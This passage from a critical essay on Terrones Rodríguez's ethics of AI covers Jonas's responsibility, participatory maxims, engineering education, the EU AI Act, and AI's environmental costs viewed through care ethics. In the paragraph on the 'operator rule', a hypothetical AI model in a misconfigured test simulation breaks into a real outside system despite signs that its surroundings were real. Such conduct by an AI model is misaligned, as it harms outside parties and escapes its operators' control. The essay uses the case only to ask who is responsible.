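3. Every project should involve the sectors it affects.
4. AI should not serve military interests in illegal occupation or in wars to plunder resources.
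5. AI should not serve the exploitation of human beings.
6. AI should promote happiness in the society that adopts it.
7. AI should not promote actions that harm the environment.
8. AI should help to fight poverty and shortages of food and other resources.
9. AI should not undermine citizens' freedom to decide in political matters.

Under the first maxim, a company that wants robots to do the work of 200 people in a warehouse could not dismiss everyone and remove the manual equipment on the day the robots arrive. It would have to keep some way of shipping goods in case the robots failed. The maxim includes no rule for how long the company should keep its old system or who should pay for it.

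The third maxim requires the company to involve the workers. It does not specify whether they may refuse the plan or only comment on it, or whether the lorry drivers and the café across the road also count as affected. Terrones Rodríguez quotes the philosopher Luis Vega Reñón, who says that public deliberation aims at consensus but does not always reach it. A dispute over 200 jobs is likely to end without consensus, and the maxims contain no procedure for that case.

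The second maxim, though it looks strict, might never stop a project. Automating one warehouse will not destabilise a national economy, so it would be permitted, and so would automating the next. A thousand such projects together might do what the maxim forbids, although each company could truthfully say that its own made no difference. Jonas noticed that the effects of technology accumulate in this way, so he addressed his imperative to public policy. The second maxim would be more useful to a government deciding how fast a whole industry should automate than to the managers of one warehouse.

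The article makes Jonas's principle the fundamental maxim of all action, but none of the nine maxims states his ban on gambling with humanity. A laboratory could prepare an alternative plan, consult everyone and still accept a small risk of catastrophe. The article also leaves open why a group that admits no absolute truths should accept an absolute ban.

One answer suits Terrones Rodríguez's method, though he does not give it. Deliberation works well for uncertain matters partly because people who decide wrongly can meet again and change course. If a gamble destroys humanity, nobody is left to correct the mistake. People who value deliberation therefore have a reason to refuse such gambles whatever they think of Jonas's metaphysics, much as supporters of democracy have a reason not to let a majority abolish elections. This argument protects humanity's existence better than its essence, because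 people could go on arguing about whether a technology had changed what it means to be human. The protection is also not quite absolute, since every available option may carry some risk of catastrophe.

### What engineers should learn

The 2024 article in *Sophia* concerns the people who build these systems. Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi looked at degrees related to AI in Spain's fifty public universities and found that 19 offered courses whose titles suggested ethics, 44 courses in all. Thirty of these taught mainly professional rules and codes. Another seven used the word "ethics" without dealing with moral philosophy, "ethical hacking" being the most obvious case. Only seven covered the social problems of AI in depth.

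Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi think codes help to put responsibility into practice, but they object that an engineer can follow a code without questioning it, and that rules about what is permitted give little guidance on what would make a society better. They borrow a distinction from the engineering ethics scholar Joseph Herkert between microethics, which deals with the choices individual engineers face at work, and macroethics, which deals with the effects of technology on society and the profession's responsibility for them. They want universities to put more effort into macroethics.

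Students would learn to notice when a technical choice is also a moral one, to examine their profession critically, and to treat the people it affects as partners in a discussion. This approach is based on Cortina's version of discourse ethics, which gives more weight to emotion and historical context than the German original. In this view, engineers should share the civic values of freedom, equality, solidarity, active respect and willingness to talk.

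This is a reasonable syllabus, but the survey gives no evidence that teaching it would change what engineers do. The survey classifies courses by their published programmes, and a dull course on macroethics may teach less than a good one on professional codes. Training also does not give engineers the authority to act on what they learn. If responsibility grows with power, as Jonas held, a junior engineer who sees a danger but cannot stop the release bears less responsibility than the manager who can.

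### When harm occurs

Suppose the warehouse company follows all this advice and consults the workers, their union, the town council and a university, and they approve the plan. Then a robot crushes somebody's foot. The company can say that everyone agreed, the council can say that it relied on the university, and the university can say that it only gave advice. This is very close to the situation Diéguez described. The process already had so many partners that nobody could find the responsible one, and Terrones Rodríguez's model adds more.

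Jonas's two senses of responsibility offer a solution. Many people can share the duty to prevent harm, and wide participation probably helps, since a warehouse worker may know about a blind corner that no engineer has noticed. But those who had the power to decide should be the ones who answer for harm afterwards. Similarly, neighbours can comment on the plans for a block of flats, but they aren't liable if it collapses. Terrones Rodríguez could easily add this to his model by requiring each deliberation to end with a named person who takes the decision and a record of the warnings that person received.

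Under the operator rule, someone is responsible, but not always the right person. If a company tests an AI model in what is meant to be a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration connects it to the internet, the model might break into a real outside system. Whoever ran the test would be responsible under the rule, but the fault may lie at least as much with whoever set up the connection, or with the developers, if their model carried on despite signs that its surroundings were real.

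Del Carril (2022) argues that moral theory cannot deal with the harms of AI by tracing them to a person who intended evil.

The European Union's AI Act divides duties in advance between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage the risks, document the design and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs.

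In the warehouse, software that allocated tasks according to workers' behaviour or monitored their performance would normally count as high-risk. The software company and the warehouse would then each have its own obligations, and after an accident an investigator could check which had failed to meet them. This division of obligations is more precise than either the operator rule or shared responsibility. The Act is less democratic than the third maxim, however, because it requires employers to tell workers before using such a system but not to give them a say in the decision. The Act does not apply to purely military systems, such as the drones for which Terrones Rodríguez adopted the operator rule.

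As *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, an amendment to the Act has postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including the management of workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Until December 2027, workers treated unfairly because of AI used to manage them have to rely mainly on labour, equality and data-protection law.

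## Care for the natural world, and how other scholars have used the work

In 2020 Terrones Rodríguez listed ways in which AI could serve the Sustainable Development Goals. In later articles he examines how AI itself harms the planet. In the fullest of them, the 2023 article in *SCIO*, he argues that responsibility in Jonas's sense extends to the whole biosphere and takes the form of care.

### The material costs of AI

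Most writing on the ethics of AI deals with privacy, jobs, bias and transparency. Terrones Rodríguez observes that when this writing mentions the environment, it is usually to discuss how AI can help. He starts instead from the fact that software needs hardware. Running algorithms uses electricity and causes carbon emissions, the hardware contains mined minerals, and the industry uses water and land. One of his sources is Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's study of the Amazon Echo smart speaker, which maps the labour, data and natural resources behind the device.

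These burdens fall on a planet already under strain. In 2009 a group of 28 scientists led by Johan Rockström identified nine "planetary boundaries", limits that are risky for humanity to cross. By 2015 researchers judged that humanity had crossed four of them, those for climate change, biodiversity loss, land use and biogeochemical flows (such as the nitrogen and phosphorus that run off farmland).

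In *Areté*, Terrones Rodríguez cites a 2017 forecast by Anders Andrae that processing data for AI could take 10% of the world's electricity by 2025. That forecast proved too high. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours that year, as Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). That is less than 2% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for only part of it. Terrones Rodríguez's earlier article, *Ética para la inteligencia artificial sostenible* (2022), described the same forecast as covering data processing in general, not just AI.

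He was right about the direction, however. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable reported this in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That would still be a small share of the world's electricity, but data centres are concentrated in certain regions, which can run short of power or water long before the global total becomes alarming. An argument from local harm would therefore be stronger than one from the 10% figure.

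The *Areté* article also overstates what follows from AI's environmental damage. Terrones Rodríguez wants developers to give up certain uses of AI because, he argues, gains in efficiency don't justify the damage. He takes this argument from Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, who drew on a study of the energy needed to train language-processing models. The argument is plausible for some uses, but he words it as though it applied to AI systems in general, and he doesn't weigh the benefits of any particular system against its harm.

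### Responsibility as care

Terrones Rodríguez links Jonas to the environment through a definition he quotes from the 1979 book: "responsibility is care, recognised as a duty, for another being". Jonas adds that care becomes worry when a threat makes that being vulnerable. Terrones Rodríguez replaces the infant in Jonas's model with the biosphere, and counts AI among the means by which people damage it.

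Terrones Rodríguez combines this with van Wynsberghe's idea of "sustainable AI", a movement to make the whole life cycle of AI products, from the first idea to training, use and governance, ecologically sounder and more just. According to his summary, her practical proposals are for ethicists to examine the effects of AI, for public and private bodies to measure its environmental impact together, and for governments to create rules for assessing its footprint. He thinks the idea still needs a theoretical foundation, and looks for one in Jonas and the ethics of care.

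Terrones Rodríguez first has to show that sustainability is a moral matter, not only a technical one. The 1987 Brundtland report for the United Nations defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Christian Becker finds three relationships in the modern concept of sustainability: among people alive now, between them and future generations, and between humans and nature. Terrones Rodríguez concludes that sustainability is what the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg calls a "moral ideal", a value that is often implicit in a society's laws and culture, that people can rarely realise in full, and that no set of rules captures completely.

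Calling sustainability an ideal reminds engineers that their choice of materials to cool a chip also affects people and places elsewhere. It helps them recognise plainly unsustainable practices without first agreeing on a perfect definition. But it is easy to claim progress towards an ideal that nobody fully reaches. If a company halves the electricity it uses per query but its customers send three times as many queries, it can report an improvement even though its total consumption has risen by half.

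The ethics of care explains how people should respond. Its best-known founder is the American psychologist Carol Gilligan. Her colleague Lawrence Kohlberg had found that women scored lower than men on his tests of moral development, and Gilligan replied that the tests might be biased. The women she listened to tended to approach moral problems through relationships and needs, and saw themselves as part of a network rather than as separate individuals. She did not claim that all women reason this way, and she wanted to widen the ethics of justice, not replace it.

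The political theorist Joan Tronto gave the idea a more public form. In her view, care depends on context, rests on the interdependence of living things, and must be democratic and inclusive. Context matters for AI because taking a million litres of water from a river does far more harm in a dry valley than in a wet one. Democracy is a safeguard because authorities have often imposed their own idea of the good in the name of caring for people.

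Terrones Rodríguez adds the idea of "generative care" from the Spanish philosopher Agustín Domingo Moratalla, who thinks care can go wrong in two ways. Institutions may reduce it to a protocol and lose sight of the person, or people may become so absorbed in the person cared for that they neglect the carer. Good care avoids both and produces new abilities and possibilities. Terrones Rodríguez suggests that such care could inspire AI engineers to create systems that do less environmental damage, and he cites work on tools that estimate the carbon emitted in training a model. These tools are useful, though an engineer might build one only to reduce electricity costs rather than out of care.

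### From people to the biosphere

Most of this theory was developed with human beings in mind. Gilligan studied how people reason about one another, and Domingo Moratalla's account is personalist, meaning it centres on the human person. Terrones Rodríguez acknowledges this about Domingo Moratalla's account but replies that it could extend to non-human beings if moral sensitivity increased. He relies on this increase throughout the article and calls it an indispensable condition of sustainability.

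Moral sensitivity has changed. Many people now object to treatment of animals that their great-grandparents hardly noticed. But a change in what people feel doesn't show that the new feeling is correct. People also become attached to cars and chatbots, and that doesn't give anyone a duty to care for a car. To tell whether moral sensitivity has grown or only changed, we need to know what makes something a proper object of care. For animals, the usual answer is that they can suffer. Rivers and the biosphere as a whole cannot, so when Terrones Rodríguez writes of the biosphere's "calls of pain", he is using a metaphor in place of an argument that it is a proper object of care.

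Arne Næss, the founder of deep ecology, held that all life has value in itself. Terrones Rodríguez distances himself from Næss's equality among living things, and in *SCIO* he does not look for a convincing theory of nature's intrinsic value. He turns instead to the United Nations' 2030 Agenda, which contains the Sustainable Development Goals. But the Agenda does not provide a reason to value nature for itself. It describes poverty as the greatest challenge facing the world, and the Brundtland definition of sustainable development concerns the needs of present and future people. A government could accept both in full and still protect a wetland only because it keeps a town from flooding.

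Jonas was more cautious about nature's moral claims and gives only limited support. In a passage that Terrones Rodríguez quotes, Jonas uses the conditional to describe an ethics that would also seek "the good of extrahuman things".

In the 2022 article, Terrones Rodríguez argues that indigenous thought should complement Gilligan's ethics, because it treats human and non-human communities as bound together from the start. He left this out in 2023. One of his examples is the Kari-Oca 2 declaration, which came out of a meeting of about 500 indigenous people at the time of the Rio+20 conference in 2012. On this view, nobody has to extend care from people to nature. But the view belongs to a larger worldview in which everything is animate and has spirit and knowledge, and most software companies and ministries do not share that worldview. Marie Battiste and James Youngblood Henderson, whom he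 quotes, warn that outsiders who learn the use of a herbal cure without its ceremonies and relationships cannot achieve the same effect. The same warning applies to borrowing an idea of care without the beliefs around it.

Terrones Rodríguez and Aparicio Payá (2025) make a more modest argument in a later article on robots, *Ética, diálogo y robótica para la sostenibilidad*. They take from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas the point that human beings live in bodies, so that the environment is a condition of human life and of any dialogue between people. Anyone who values either so has reason to protect the climate, water and soil, whatever they think about the rights of rivers. This argument would not protect a species on which nobody depends, but it may be enough for most decisions about AI, because emissions and water shortages harm people too.

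### Assessing a product

In *SCIO*, Terrones Rodríguez also sketches how the ethics of care could guide the assessment of an AI system. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ethicists and technical experts draw up an overview of the moral problems linked to the system's environmental impact over its whole life cycle.
2. They analyse these problems and evaluate the most important ones.
3. They identify the principles, values and norms that the particular product puts at risk.
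4. Designers change the product in response.

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre beside a river in a dry region, to run a program that warns farmers of crop disease. The overview would cover the water, the electricity, the mines that supply the chips and the waste created when the company replaces them. The analysis might single out water, because the river already runs low in August. At the third step, the participants would identify a conflict between the farmers' livelihoods and the needs of downstream households and the river's fish. The designers might then choose a cooling system that uses less water but more electricity.

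The procedure would probably improve the project, but it would replace one conflict with another. It includes no rule for deciding how much extra electricity is worth using to save a litre of water, or whether the farmers' gain would justify the loss if the river still lost its fish. It also ends with a change of design, so it is unclear when the participants could conclude that the company should not build at all.

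Elsewhere in the article, Terrones Rodríguez does ask whether people should do without a device that brings no considerable human benefit. This test would rule out frivolous products, but it doesn't settle what to do when the benefit is large, which is where the hard conflicts arise. It also uses human benefit as the measure, which is odd in an ethics that is meant not to centre on human beings.

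Conflicts can arise within nature as well. Terrones Rodríguez and Aparicio Payá praise environmental robots such as COTSbot, an underwater vehicle that searches for the crown-of-thorns starfish, a predator of coral. It is meant to control the starfish, so whoever sends it out has decided to favour one living thing over another. Most people would side with the reef, and probably rightly, but "care for all living beings" doesn't explain why. The usual reason is that many species depend on the reef, and that reasoning requires judging the value of whole ecosystems as well as responding to vulnerable creatures.

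The procedure would be more decisive if it included limits that no benefit could override. Jonas's concern with irreversible damage suggests setting them where the damage could not be undone. For example, a water authority could set a minimum flow for the river, refuse any project that would breach it, and leave the participants to weigh everything else. The planetary boundaries are less suitable as limits because no single data centre crosses one.

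Limits require measurement, but the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, one of the article's sources, objects to treating vulnerability as a property that experts can calculate and manage. He thinks it takes on meaning in relationships, as people experience them through technology, and Terrones Rodríguez adopts this view. The view has some merit, since a flow rate does not show what a river means to a village that has fished it for generations. But without the flow rate, nobody can tell whether the company is keeping to the limit. Human experience is also an awkward basis for duties to things that have no experience. Van Wynsberghe's measurements and rules would do more to protect the river, and Coeckelbergh's approach would help people decide what to measure.

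### The environment as a fifth partner

In *Areté*, Terrones Rodríguez complains that both van Wynsberghe and Coeckelbergh remain too theoretical. He proposes putting sustainable AI into practice through the "quintuple helix", a model of innovation developed by Elias Carayannis and David Campbell. It adds the natural environment to the four partners in his earlier model of open and responsible innovation.

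Critics had already attacked the original triple helix. John Ziman feared that science tied to local, practical problems would become less universal and objective. Terry Shinn doubted that its results, drawn from particular places, could be generalised. Aant Elzinga suspected that it would subordinate science to political and industrial interests. Terrones Rodríguez thinks that such critics undervalue interdisciplinary work and the importance of solving social problems. This is a fair answer to Ziman, but it does not answer Elzinga's worry. That worry is particularly serious in AI, because companies own much of the computing power and data that researchers need. Adding civil society to the model might help if its members had some power over the outcome.

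The fifth partner, the environment, poses a more basic problem because it cannot speak for itself. Terrones Rodríguez and Aparicio Payá come closest to dealing with this. They combine the quintuple helix with discourse ethics, describe the environment as one of the parties most affected by technology, and hold that a fair dialogue must include the interests of future generations and the protection of natural beings. In practice, people must speak for them. A fisherman, a conservation charity and the data-centre company could each claim to know what is good for the river, and would probably disagree. The article does not explain how to choose among them. An independent body with its own scientists and the power to delay a project would be one answer.

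Terrones Rodríguez and Aparicio Payá also warn that robots looking after nature may run on non-renewable energy, and that people may lose their own sense of responsibility if they hand over too much of the work.

The model depends heavily on goodwill. Terrones Rodríguez ends the *Areté* article by admitting that the model cannot work without the commitment of AI experts, which is not always easy to obtain. He suggests first cultivating an ethics of responsibility and care among them. That may persuade some engineers, but a company under pressure to expand will need a stronger reason, such as a legal limit or a higher price for water.

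### Citations and replies

Web searches in December 2026 for Terrones Rodríguez's name and the titles of his articles found no independent work that cites him and no sustained reply to his argument. There may well be passing citations, which such searches easily miss and which Dialnet, Redalyc, SciELO and the citation indexes record more fully. Passing citations would show only that other writers found his articles relevant, not that they had assessed his use of Jonas, his version of responsible AI or his case for sustainability.

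Other scholars have worked with Terrones Rodríguez. He and Rocha Bernardi, who is based at Caxias do Sul in Brazil, brought Cortina's applied ethics to engineering degrees. Manuel Aparicio Payá, of the University of Murcia, has written with him about environmental robots. In *Desconfianza estética y conflictos ético-políticos ante el reto de la inteligencia artificial confiable*, Jiménez González and Terrones Rodríguez (2024) start their discussion of trust and film from the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. These collaborations show that colleagues in Spain and Brazil find the approach useful, but co-authors are not independent judges of it. Publication in a journal shows only that the editors and reviewers considered an argument worth printing, not that they agreed with it.

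The main objections that bear on his work were therefore aimed at other writers. Apel and Echeverría criticised Jonas. Gutiérrez Gutiérrez (2025), in *Estatuto ético y antropológico de las inteligencias artificiales*, criticises much of the literature on AI ethics as a "laundry list" of concerns, such as job losses, digital security and the manipulation of news. His examples include the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, but he does not mention Terrones Rodríguez.

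The complaint would fit Terrones Rodríguez only in part. In *Areté* he covers bias, opacity, jobs, drones, driverless cars and human enhancement in about two pages before he reaches the environment, but he tries to give these concerns a common basis in responsibility. Gutiérrez Gutiérrez would probably still be dissatisfied, because he thinks the central problem is whether AI systems are persons or things. He concludes that at present they are things. If he is right, Terrones Rodríguez's questions about what people do to one another and to the planet with AI are not secondary.
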